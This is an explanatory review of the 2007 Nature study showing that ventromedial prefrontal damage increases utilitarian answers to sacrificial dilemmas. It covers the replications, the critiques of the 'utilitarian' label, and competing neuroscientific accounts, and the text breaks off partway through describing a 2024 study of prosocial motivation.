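# Koenigs et al. 2007: ventromedial prefrontal damage and utilitarian moral judgment

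## What did the 2007 study do, and what did it find?

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (*Nature*, March 2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. This region helps people generate emotional responses and use them to make decisions. The researchers gave the patients a series of imaginary problems, most of them moral, and compared their answers with those of healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The groups answered alike on most kinds of problem, but when the person answering would have to harm someone directly to save several others, the VMPFC patients accepted the harm more often. The researchers concluded that emotion helps produce ordinary moral judgments about such cases.

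### The trolley cases

The best-known problems of this kind come from moral philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five men working on it and a track with one. Foot assumed that the driver should steer toward the one man. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander who can throw a switch, and added a second case. A trolley is heading for five workmen, and you are standing on a footbridge over the track next to a very fat man. If you push him over the railing, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley. In both cases, acting would kill one person and save five. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she asked about the footbridge said that pushing the man was not permissible.

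Later surveys found the same ordering but much less agreement about the push. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put both cases to 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% favored diverting the trolley and 51% favored pushing the man. About a third of these volunteers were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. But in every country, more people favored diverting the trolley than pushing the man.

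Psychologists call a case like this, in which harming one person would save several others, a sacrificial dilemma. In this research, they call an answer that endorses the harm a utilitarian judgment, after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. They call an answer that rejects the harm a deontological judgment, after theories in which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. The labels describe only the answers, so someone can approve of the push without having any view about utilitarianism.

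Philosophers have looked for a principle that permits turning the trolley but forbids pushing the man. One candidate is that pushing uses the man as a means, whereas the worker on the side track just happens to be there. Thomson challenged this with a variant in which the side track loops back toward the five, so that only the lone worker's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. Turning the trolley then uses the worker as a means too, but she still thought it permissible.

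### From brain scans to brain damage

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene and four co-authors asked instead why people answer the two cases differently, whether or not a good principle supports the difference. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of throwing a switch, and that this reaction leads people to say no to pushing.

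To test it, they sorted moral dilemmas into two classes. A dilemma was personal if the act could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if that harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. All others were impersonal. The team called this division a "first cut". In two experiments, each with nine participants in a scanner, personal dilemmas raised activity in brain areas that earlier work had linked to emotion. Participants also took longer to approve a personal harm than to reject one, as would be expected if approval meant overriding a reaction. *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004), a further imaging study, found more activity in several frontal and parietal regions when people gave utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas.

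Scans like these show which areas are active while someone judges, but not whether the emotion produced the judgment or followed from it, as Young and Koenigs (2007) point out in their review, *Investigating emotion in moral cognition*. A person might first conclude that the push is wrong and then feel horror at it. In Greene's 2001 experiments, magnetic interference also kept the team from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, the inner part of which belongs to the VMPFC.

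Brain damage offers a more direct test because it takes away a region's normal function. The VMPFC sends signals to deeper regions that produce the bodily responses involved in emotion, and its neurons encode the emotional value of what a person perceives. People with VMPFC damage tend to become emotionally flat and show little compassion, shame or guilt, though they can also react angrily when provoked. Their general intelligence, logical reasoning and knowledge of social and moral rules usually remain intact.

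Koenigs and colleagues drew two rival predictions from this. If emotion helps cause moral judgments, the patients should endorse personal harms unusually often but answer impersonal scenarios like everyone else. If emotion only follows judgment, they should answer both kinds of scenario normally.

An earlier result gave some support to the first prediction. Most people with frontotemporal dementia, which blunts emotion early on, approved of pushing the man as well as pulling the lever. But the disease damages several frontal and temporal areas at once, as Young and Koenigs note, so researchers couldn't attribute the change to any one of them. Patients with localized brain damage and otherwise intact mental abilities allowed a clearer test.

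### The patients and the comparison groups

The six patients came from a registry at the University of Iowa. Two had lost the tissue when surgeons removed a tumor, and four when an artery at the base of the brain ruptured. (Caltech's press release, *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows*, wrongly gives tumor surgery as the cause in all six.) The damage lay on both sides of the brain. All six were injured as adults, so they had grown up with a working VMPFC and had learned the usual moral rules. Young and Koenigs describe two people injured in early childhood who, as adults, still justified moral choices mainly by the wish to avoid punishment, while people injured in adulthood give justifications at a normal adult level.

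The patients' intellect was largely intact, with full-scale IQs from 84 to 143. None had a disturbed baseline mood. Two scored below the normal range on a general memory index, and a third scored below it on a card-sorting test of flexible thinking and on a test of suppressing a habitual response.

The patients' emotional impairments were more uniform. When they looked at emotionally charged pictures, such as mutilations and social disasters, all six had impaired skin conductance responses, the small changes in the skin's electrical conductance that accompany arousal. A clinical neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses used interviews and reports from relatives to rate each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 3 (severely impaired), five patients scored 3 on every measure. The sixth scored 2 for empathy and embarrassment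 and 1 for guilt.

The study had two comparison groups. One was made up of twelve healthy people from Iowa. The other was made up of twelve patients whose brain injuries had spared the VMPFC and three other areas important for emotion: the amygdala, the insula and the right somatosensory cortices. These patients helped separate the effect of losing the VMPFC from the effect of having any brain injury. Ten of them took the picture test, and all responded normally. The researchers matched the groups for age, gender and ethnicity.

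### The fifty scenarios

Each participant read 50 short scenarios adapted from Greene's 2004 set. Each scenario took up two screens of text, followed by a third screen with a question in the form "Would you … in order to …?" Participants could spend as long as they liked on the first two screens, then had 25 seconds to read the question and press yes or no. Yes always meant that they would take the proposed action.

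Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were impersonal, including one about diverting a runaway boxcar toward one person and one about lying on a résumé. Twenty-one were personal, including the footbridge scenario. Ten other healthy people rated how emotionally charged the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal acts averaged 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0, so the two classes differed as the hypothesis required.

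Koenigs et al. asked participants what they *would* do, whereas Greene's team had asked whether the act was "appropriate". Koenigs et al. treat a yes as a moral judgment, though someone could think an act right and doubt that they would do it, or the reverse. The review *The role of social cognition in decision making* calls such dilemmas "off-line", meaning that no one acts on the answers and nothing follows from them, so the patients' behavior in a real emergency remains unknown.

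Koenigs et al. then divided the 21 personal scenarios again, based on how the two comparison groups had answered them. They classified eight as low-conflict. On seven of these, everyone in both groups had given the same answer, and on the eighth, only one healthy participant had answered differently. They classified the other 13, on which neither group was unanimous, as high-conflict.

Two scenarios about babies show the difference between high and low conflict. In the high-conflict one, you are hiding in a cellar with a group of townspeople while enemy soldiers search the house, and your baby starts to cry. If the soldiers hear, they will kill everyone, including the baby, and the only way to prevent this is to smother the child. In the low-conflict one, a parent could abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it, and participants in both comparison groups rejected this. Healthy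 participants took significantly longer to respond to the high-conflict scenarios, which fits the idea that they felt torn. However, raters had found the two sets of scenarios about equally emotional.

### The results

The groups differed significantly on the personal scenarios but not on the non-moral or impersonal ones. The whole difference came from the high-conflict personal scenarios.

| Scenarios | Patients against healthy participants | Patients against brain-damaged participants |
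|---|---|---|
| Non-moral (18) and impersonal (11) | No significant difference (all P > 0.29) | No significant difference (all P > 0.29) |
| All personal (21) | Odds ratio 2.81 (P = 0.04) | Odds ratio 3.30 (P = 0.006) |
| Low-conflict personal (8) | Every patient rejected the act in every case | Every patient rejected the act in every case |
| High-conflict personal (13) | Odds ratio 4.70 (P = 0.05) | Odds ratio 5.38 (P = 0.02) |

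The odds of a yes are the number of yes answers divided by the number of no answers, and an odds ratio compares those odds between two groups. An odds ratio of 4.70 means that the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times the healthy group's, not that patients said yes 4.7 times as often. If half the healthy group endorsed an act, their odds would be 1 to 1 and the patients' odds would be 4.7 to 1, so about 82% of the patients would have endorsed it. If only a fifth of the healthy group endorsed the act, the same ratio would imply that about 54% of the patients did.

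The P values give the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Those in the table are already corrected for the number of comparisons. Results are conventionally called significant when P is below 0.05, so the high-conflict comparison with healthy participants is right at the threshold. The comparison with brain-damaged participants has stronger statistical support and is more informative, since both groups had injured brains. The two comparison groups barely differed from each other (odds ratios of 0.85 on all personal scenarios and 0.87 on the high-conflict ones, neither close to significance), so brain injury in general does not seem to make people more likely to give utilitarian answers.

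In each of the 13 high-conflict scenarios, a larger share of the patients said yes than of either comparison group. This makes it unlikely that one or two unusual scenarios produced the result. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that one or two unusual patients did, because the same six people answered all 13 scenarios, and a single changed answer shifts the group's percentage on a scenario by almost 17 points.

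The rise in the odds ratio from 2.81 to 4.70 is not a separate finding either. Removing eight scenarios that almost nobody endorsed widens an existing gap between the groups on this measure by arithmetic alone. The patients' unanimous rejection of those eight low-conflict scenarios does add information, because the way the study selected them did not guarantee it. It shows that the patients were not indifferent to harm in general and were not just answering yes to everything.

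### What the authors inferred

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who lack an emotional reaction to harming someone may rely on the explicit norms they still know, such as promoting the welfare of the greater number and not harming others. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks the rule against harm and saves no one, so the patients reject it, as other people do. Smothering the baby in the cellar would save a group of people. Most people's revulsion weighs against doing it, but on this account the patients feel little or none. Ralph Adolphs, a co-author, said more bluntly in the Caltech release that the patients do not have the conflict between emotion and reason that other people have.

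In the cellar scenario, both norms apply and support opposite choices, but Koenigs et al. do not explain why the norm about welfare should take priority once the emotion is gone. Their account also depends heavily on dividing the personal scenarios into high- and low-conflict sets, since the two sets were equally emotional and the groups differed on only one of them. That division is based on how the comparison groups answered rather than on what the scenarios contain, an objection Kahane and Shackel (2008) raised in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*

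Koenigs et al. also inferred the role of emotion from the effects of the damage. They showed that the patients responded weakly to disturbing pictures and, by their relatives' accounts, felt little guilt or empathy at home, but they did not record any bodily sign of emotion while the patients were deciding about the baby or the footbridge. In 2007 they wrote that the findings "support a necessary role for emotion". Replying to Kahane and Shackel the following year, they called a causal role for emotion "a plausible interpretation" and named such recordings as the missing data. Later patient studies supplied some of these data. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with this damage show weaker skin conductance responses when they face personal dilemmas.

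## Has the result held up, and did it measure utilitarian judgment?

An early criticism of the 2007 study was that the harm in many of its scenarios mainly serves the person who commits it. Accepting a harm can be a utilitarian judgment only if the harm serves a greater good. In one scenario, a young architect could push a despicable boss off a building and pass the death off as an accident. This scenario counts as personal, but utilitarianism does not support pushing the boss.

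For *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, the philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel had five professional moral philosophers independently sort the scenarios by the considerations that could support each answer. By this classification, only 45% of the impersonal scenarios and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. The whole difference between the groups had come from the 13 high-conflict scenarios, and eight of these offered such a choice. Two of the eight low-conflict scenarios also did, but the patients had rejected the harm in both. Kahane and Shackel concluded that it was too early to say that the patients had a utilitarian bias.

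Koenigs and colleagues replied in the same issue by re-sorting their data as the philosophers had proposed. This gave them 15 scenarios with a utilitarian option: eight high-conflict, two low-conflict and five impersonal. The patients chose that option 71% of the time, against 51% for the healthy participants and 49% for the brain-damaged comparison group (P = 0.012). On average, a patient gave about three more utilitarian answers out of 15 than a comparison participant. Neither comparison group chose the utilitarian option more often than the patients in any of the 15 scenarios. In nine other scenarios, which set self-interest against duty, the patients accepted the proposed act 6% of the time, against 2% and 10% in the comparison groups, but the difference was not reliable (P = 0.31).

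The philosophers sorted the scenarios by content, so the reanalysis answers the objection that the result depended on sorting them by how people had responded. It also makes it unlikely that the patients had simply become selfish, though six people and nine scenarios are too few to rule out a modest change. Because the reanalysis reused the same six patients' answers, it could not show whether other patients would respond this way.

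It also could not deal with the wording of the "would you" question. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, cite an experiment in which the same people judged whether an act was wrong and said whether they would do it. In dilemmas like the footbridge, 69% called the act wrong, which suggests that 31% found it permissible, yet only 8% said they would do it. So the VMPFC patients might agree with everyone else about what is wrong and differ only in what they think they would do.

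### Replications in other patients

In an Italian replication, *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007) tested seven patients and 12 healthy people on 45 of Greene's scenarios, asking, as Greene had, whether the act was appropriate. The patients approved of personal harms more often and faster than the healthy participants, but answered normally on the impersonal and non-moral scenarios. The wording of the Iowa question therefore can't be the whole explanation, although "appropriate" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the act is permissible or that it is required. The study had no comparison group with damage elsewhere in the brain, and its scenarios came from the same flawed set.

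Moretto and colleagues (2010), a team that included two of Ciaramelli's co-authors, filled the first of these gaps. They compared eight VMPFC patients with 18 healthy people and seven people whose brain damage lay outside the frontal lobes, and again found that the VMPFC patients approved of harm more in high-conflict scenarios.

In Iowa, Thomas, Croft and Tranel (2011) gave 29 dilemmas to nine VMPFC patients and nine people with other brain damage. *Harming Kin to Save Strangers* included dilemmas in which participants could save a group of strangers by indirectly harming a member of their own family. The VMPFC patients also accepted these harms more often than the comparison group. In 2007 the patients had answered impersonal scenarios normally, but those scenarios were also less upsetting than the personal ones. The difference between the patients and other people may therefore depend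 more on how upsetting a harm is than on whether they would inflict it directly.

Some of the studies that found the shift tested the same patients. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, by Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, surveyed 27 studies of moral thinking after brain injury. Five of them gave sacrificial dilemmas to people with VMPFC damage: the 2007 study, the three just described, and one from 2014 that focused on childhood injuries. All five found the shift. The 2014 study, which also came from Iowa, reused the six original patients as its adult group. The 2011 study probably includes some of them too, since Daniel Tranel co-wrote both it and the 2007 study, and the youngest age at injury was 33 in each. The evidence on adults comes from between 17 and 30 people, depending on how many patients the Iowa and Italian teams reused.

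Lloyd and colleagues did not pool the results, so their review gives no average effect size. The closest to a null result in the review is from Ziaei and colleagues (2019), who found normal answers in six people with damage to the right frontopolar cortex, at the front tip of the brain. Because the study had so few patients and concerned a different region, it is weak evidence against the VMPFC finding.

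Results from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, are a better reason for caution. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that five patients with damage there endorsed sacrifice less often than healthy people, the reverse of the VMPFC pattern. In the same year, Craver and colleagues reported that 12 such patients judged much as healthy people did. Studies this small can easily produce conflicting results. The VMPFC studies are no larger, and their agreement counts in their favor, but small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

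The shift may not be specific to VMPFC damage either. Martins and colleagues (2012), also in Lloyd's survey, found more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas in 29 people with head injuries affecting the frontal, temporal or occipital lobes. But such injuries often bruise the underside of the frontal lobes, so some of these people may also have had VMPFC damage.

### Childhood injury and dementia

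The 2014 Iowa study, by Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, tested eight people who had VMPFC damage by about age 16. They answered the same 50 scenarios as the original patients, but the researchers divided the low-conflict scenarios into two groups. These were scenarios in which a person could gain something by breaking a moral rule, and scenarios in which a mild wrong, such as lying to protect people from physical harm, would help someone else.

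The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that patients with early damage endorsed high-conflict harms more often than the comparison groups, as the adult patients had. Unlike the adult patients, they also endorsed self-serving acts significantly more often than any other group. One person injured in early childhood said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. The tendency was strongest in those injured before age five and weaker in those injured during their school years. Like the other groups, these patients approved of most of the mild wrongs that would help someone, so they were not indifferent to other people.

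This fits the suggestion that the adult patients rely on rules they learned before their injury. It also shows how little we can infer about someone's motives from a single yes. Someone who would smother the baby in the cellar may want to save the townspeople, but the soldiers would kill the parent as well, so a selfish person has a reason to give the same answer. The two groups of patients differ only in their answers to the self-serving scenarios.

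The same ambiguity affects the evidence from frontotemporal dementia. Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, gave a Dutch translation of the 50 scenarios to 19 healthy people and 13 patients with the behavioral variant, which first alters personality and conduct. The groups did not differ on the high-conflict scenarios (P = 0.65), where the Iowa patients had stood out, but they did differ on the low-conflict ones (P = 0.021). The latter figure comes from a one-sided test with no correction for multiple comparisons. A two-sided test would roughly double it, and correcting for even two comparisons would then raise it above 0.05.

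Van den Stock and colleagues suggest that the disease dulls weak emotional cues first, so patients still react to the strong ones in high-conflict scenarios. But the people who rated the original scenarios found the two sets about equally emotional. A simpler reading is that the patients may have been more willing to put self-interest ahead of duty. By Kahane and Shackel's count, five of the eight low-conflict scenarios set self-interest against duty, and a sixth mixes self-interest with other considerations. In the example Van den Stock and colleagues give, a driver could leave an injured hiker by the roadside, where he will probably lose his leg, to keep blood off the car's leather seats. They scored a yes as utilitarian. If the difference is real, these patients may resemble the people injured in childhood more than the adults in the 2007 study. Seven of the 13 patients had shrinkage mainly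 in the temporal rather than the frontal lobes, although those who said yes most often in low-conflict scenarios tended to have less gray matter in the VMPFC.

A recent review draws a stronger conclusion about dementia than this would suggest. In *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of them on the same form of frontotemporal dementia, and concluded that patients with this form consistently show a utilitarian bias. Yet six of those 12 studies tested judgments of attempted and accidental harm, moral emotions, or knowledge of social norms, rather than answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

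The other six studies had conflicting results. Fong and colleagues (2017) found that patients were more willing than healthy people to commit a personal harm but not an impersonal one, which matches the pattern seen with VMPFC damage. Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues (2021) found that their 26 patients made normal decisions but felt unusually good about them afterward. One of the remaining studies described a single patient, and another compared patients only with each other. Capitani and colleagues warn that the tasks varied widely, that many samples were small and that researchers often failed to control for how advanced the disease was.

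The review's comparison with Alzheimer's disease is more useful. People with Alzheimer's usually keep their aversion to harming someone directly even as their memory and reasoning decline, so general mental deterioration doesn't seem to be enough to produce the shift.

### Does "utilitarian" describe the answers?

The shift in VMPFC patients looks real, though it has been measured less precisely than five agreeing studies might suggest. Kahane and Shackel object to calling it utilitarian. They argue that anyone who accepts even one principled exception to maximizing overall well-being is not a utilitarian. Most deontologists think that the duty not to harm gives way when enough is at stake, and many would permit killing one person to save a thousand. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge to save five may hold the same kind of view, with a lower threshold. Asking whether they would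 push him to save only two would help distinguish this view from utilitarianism.

The patients' answers support this. One of the low-conflict scenarios was the transplant case, a standard example in arguments against utilitarianism, in which a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save several others. All six patients refused. Kahane and Shackel also point to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer leaves both players worse off, yet VMPFC patients do so more often than healthy people. Kahane and Shackel interpret this as a concern for fairness and retribution. It might equally be anger, but neither is a utilitarian motive.

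Another possibility is that brain injury makes people more likely to give counterintuitive answers of any kind. In most sacrificial dilemmas the utilitarian answer is the counterintuitive one, so the usual scenarios can't distinguish a tendency toward utilitarian answers from a tendency toward counterintuitive ones. Rowley and colleagues (2018), whose study is included in Lloyd and colleagues' survey, used ten dilemmas in which the deontological answer is intuitive and ten in which the utilitarian one is. In both sets, 30 people with head injuries were more inclined toward the counterintuitive answer than 30 healthy people were. The survey doesn't link those injuries to the VMPFC, so the result shows only that the possibility needs testing in VMPFC patients.

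Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) extended the objection to healthy people in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*. A utilitarian should care equally about everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. In their experiments, people who more often endorsed sacrificing one person to save others scored higher on psychopathic traits, gave less to charity, and were no more inclined to think that we must make sacrifices for people far away.

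This led the group to divide utilitarian thinking into two parts. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt someone to bring about a better outcome, and impartial beneficence is the commitment to promoting everyone's good, even at great personal sacrifice. *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) describes the questionnaire that measures them. One of its five beneficence items says a person is morally required to give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life. One of its four harm items says it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. The two scores vary independently. People with more empathic concern tend to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm.

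Capraro and colleagues then asked which part depends on intuition. In their first experiment, 263 people filled in the questionnaire after reading a text that encouraged them to rely on either emotion or reason. Those encouraged to use reason agreed more with instrumental harm, averaging 4.27 on a seven-point scale against 3.54. The two groups hardly differed on impartial beneficence (4.02 and 4.14). If emotion restrains only support for instrumental harm, losing emotion should make people more willing to harm without making them care more about strangers.

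Conway, Greene and colleagues (2018) defended the label "utilitarian" in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They argue that researchers call a judgment utilitarian because it favors the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. They also point out that a person may approve of sacrificing someone because they care a great deal about the number of lives saved or because they have little aversion to causing harm.

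To separate these, they compared dilemmas in which the harm does more good than damage with dilemmas in which it does not. Someone who rejects harm in both kinds has a strong deontological tendency, while someone who rejects it only in the second kind has a strong utilitarian one. People with more antisocial traits had a weaker deontological tendency, not a stronger utilitarian one. On this account, Kahane, Everett and colleagues found a link with psychopathy because some people who say yes don't much mind causing harm. The claim that other people say yes out of concern for the lives at stake could still be true.

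The adult VMPFC patients could belong with either. They refuse self-serving harms, which shows that they distinguish between helping others and helping themselves. That is enough to call them utilitarian in the modest sense that Conway and colleagues defend. It doesn't justify the claim Koenigs and colleagues made to Kahane and Shackel in 2008 that the patients were abnormally utilitarian "regardless of how 'utilitarian' is defined", because people with an ordinary concern for the number of lives saved and less aversion to causing harm would give the same answers. To show anything more, researchers would have to ask the patients what they would give up for a stranger, but the five VMPFC studies instead asked them about sacrificing other people.

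## Why do the patients answer this way?

According to Greene's dual-process theory, the patients accept more harm because they have lost an emotional reaction that makes most people refuse. Greene (2009) holds in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that automatic emotional responses drive typical deontological judgments, while controlled reasoning drives typical utilitarian ones.

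In a healthy person, the feeling against pushing the man off the footbridge conflicts with the calculation that one death is better than five, and is usually strong enough to make the person reject the push. The feeling against throwing a switch is weaker, so people usually follow the calculation. In Greene's model, as *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* explains it, the VMPFC handles strong emotional responses, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, handles deliberation. The anterior cingulate cortex detects a conflict between the two, and the front part of the dorsolateral cortex can then help reasoning override the feeling.

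Damage to the VMPFC removes the emotional aversion to causing harm but spares reasoning. A patient who considers smothering the baby in the cellar therefore has little aversion to override, and says yes. In most low-conflict scenarios, reasoning also favors a no, so the patients still say no.

Koenigs and colleagues did not explain why the norm about welfare should prevail over the norm against harm. One possible explanation is that the objection to harm gets most of its force from emotion, so it weakens when the emotion goes. But then the patients should also have approved of killing one person for organs in the transplant case, which all six refused to do. Either some aversion survives the damage, or the patients also follow rules they learned before it.

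### The Ultimatum Game and the exchange with Moll

The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza disputed Greene's explanation in *Moral judgments, emotions and the utilitarian brain* (2007). According to Scientific American's *When Morality Is Hard to Like* (2008), they argued that VMPFC patients often reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, whereas someone with dulled emotions and intact reasoning should accept any money offered. General emotional blunting therefore can't explain the patients' behavior in both the game and the moral dilemmas.

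Moll and de Oliveira-Souza propose that the patients have lost guilt, compassion and empathy. On their view, these feelings arise when the VMPFC helps combine basic states such as sadness and attachment with a sense of an action's consequences. Anger survives because it relies more on the outer prefrontal cortex and on deeper regions. The patients would therefore feel little for the man on the footbridge but still resent an insulting offer. The researchers cite scans in which the VMPFC was active when people saw a hungry child and when they gave up money for charity. They regard giving to charity as both utilitarian and emotional, which fits poorly with an account that sets reason against feeling.

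Koenigs and colleagues had already given a similar account of the game in their 2007 paper. They attributed the rejections to anger, which VMPFC patients can still show when someone frustrates or provokes them. An unfair offer is real and comes at the patient's own expense, whereas a sacrificial dilemma is imaginary and concerns other people.

The Ultimatum Game is therefore good evidence against general blunting, but Greene's theory requires only the loss of the aversion to harming someone. In Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's account, too, cold reasoning gains the advantage once prosocial feeling is gone. Greene holds that feeling and reasoning normally compete as separate processes, while Moll and de Oliveira-Souza hold that they work together to form a moral sentiment. The patients' answers are compatible with both views.

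Moll and de Oliveira-Souza also disagreed with Greene about anatomy. They thought the patients' answers contradicted his model, according to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025). Greene's 2004 scans had linked utilitarian answers to the anterior dorsolateral cortex, so damage there should have made such answers rarer. In *Why are VMPFC Patients More Utilitarian?* (2007), Greene replied that the damage that mattered was near the midline. He argued that it had removed the emotional reaction, and so the need to control it, while another dorsolateral area was intact and could support the reasoning. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza answered in *Response to Greene* that the 2004 scans had not tied this other area specifically to utilitarian choices in high-conflict cases.

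In the 2007 paper, Koenigs and colleagues describe damage confined to the VMPFC on both sides, map it on the brain's inner surface and in cross-sections, and mention no dorsolateral damage. But Quinlan and Cohen place the damage in what Greene called the anterior dorsolateral cortex. The numbering of brain areas may have caused the confusion. Greene's team labeled their anterior dorsolateral region as Brodmann areas 10 and 46, and area 10 extends across the front of the brain to the midline. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* counts area 10 as part of the VMPFC. If the patients' dorsolateral cortex was intact, Greene's model would predict their answers.

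### Bodily signs of emotion

Moretto and colleagues (2010) measured skin conductance while their VMPFC patients and comparison groups considered the dilemmas, which the 2007 study had not done. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger skin conductance responses to the dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm. The VMPFC patients did not produce the response that healthy people show before endorsing it.

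The skin conductance response comes before the answer, so it can't simply be a reaction to having judged the act wrong. This is the best evidence that the patients' emotions differ at the moment of decision, but it can't settle the dispute with Moll. Skin conductance measures arousal, and a missing response could reflect a lack of either horror at the act or compassion for the victim. And because VMPFC damage weakens bodily responses in general, some patients might feel an aversion that no longer shows in their skin conductance.

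### Intentions, imagination and overall value

Other experiments suggest that the damage does more than remove emotions that compete with reasoning. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (2010), Young, Bechara and colleagues tested nine VMPFC patients, five of whom had taken part in the 2007 study. The participants read 24 everyday stories and rated what someone had done from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The stories differed in whether the person meant to cause harm and whether they caused it. In a failed attempt, for example, someone might put sugar in a friend's coffee believing it to be poison.

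The patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than either comparison group did (P ≤ 0.001). They did not differ significantly from the other groups on harmless acts, accidents or successful attempts. All nine patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidental harms, while the comparison groups tended to rate accidental harms as slightly more permissible. The patients still judged a failed attempt more harshly than an innocent act, so they did understand what people intended.

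Young and colleagues suggest that VMPFC damage weakens emotional responses to things a person has to infer, such as an intention, more than responses to visible outcomes. They infer this from earlier work on such patients, since they did not measure emotion during the task. The patients seem to have relied heavily on what actually happened. Intact reasoning about consequences does not describe their ratings well either, because someone reasoning carefully about consequences would worry that a would-be poisoner might succeed next time.

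Studying people with hippocampal damage gives another reason to doubt that moral judgments depend only on emotion and reasoning. McCormick and colleagues gave the 2007 scenarios, with British wording, to five men with damage to the hippocampus and 11 healthy men. The patients endorsed 34% of the high-conflict harms, against 65% for the healthy men, although they performed normally on tests of intelligence and mental control. Afterward, the patients mostly said they had followed their gut feeling and had not pictured the scenes in particular detail. The healthy men more often described vivid scenes and said they had thought about the future benefits of saving people.

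McCormick and colleagues conclude that people need to imagine the consequences of an act before they can weigh them against their aversion to it. On this view, the hippocampal patients could reason but could not give the lives saved enough weight. The skin conductance data are of limited help because the patients' heightened arousal was not specific to harm. The patients responded more strongly than the healthy men to every type of scenario, including non-moral ones such as which way to steer a turnip harvester.

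Endorsement also varies a lot between healthy groups. McCormick and colleagues put the 2007 VMPFC patients' endorsement rate on the high-conflict scenarios at 70.5%, only slightly above that of their own healthy British men. The 2007 odds ratio implies that healthy people in Iowa endorsed only about a third of these harms. The patients' answers were therefore unusual for Iowa but might not have stood out among the British men.

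Greene later revised his view of what the VMPFC does. In *Integrative moral judgment*, Shenhav and Greene (2014) asked people in a scanner to assess the options in moral dilemmas by how bad each option felt, how much good it would do, and how acceptable it was overall. Hu and Jiang (2014) summarize the results in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*. The VMPFC was most active during the overall judgments. People with more activity there gave more utilitarian answers, while people with more activity in the amygdala gave fewer. Shenhav and Greene concluded that the VMPFC combines emotional and other signals into an overall value.

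Hu and Jiang object that this predicts the wrong effect of damage. If the VMPFC only combines signals, losing it should let the amygdala's aversion act on the choice directly, and patients should reject harmful actions more often. Perhaps the amygdala's signal can reach the decision only through the VMPFC. The Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage* describes Greene's view in roughly these terms. But then damage should also block the information about outcomes that the VMPFC combines with the emotion. The patients clearly still use that information, so the revised account would need another route for it to reach the decision.

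Hu and Jiang propose that the VMPFC both creates and adjusts emotion. It compares an act with a moral principle and works with the amygdala to produce an aversion, which it can later soften in light of the situation. In sacrificial dilemmas, damage keeps the aversion from arising. In the Ultimatum Game, an unfair offer causes anger without the VMPFC's help, and damage keeps the patient from softening it. This accounts for both results, but only by giving the damage a different effect in each task, so researchers would need separate evidence of which process each task depends on.

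### Do the patients care more about others?

If VMPFC patients endorsed sacrifice out of greater concern for the people it saves, they should also be more willing to put effort into helping others. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested this in 25 such patients, 15 people with brain damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. In each round, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. The credits were converted into money. Participants kept the money from half the rounds, and an anonymous person they had briefly met received the money from the other half.

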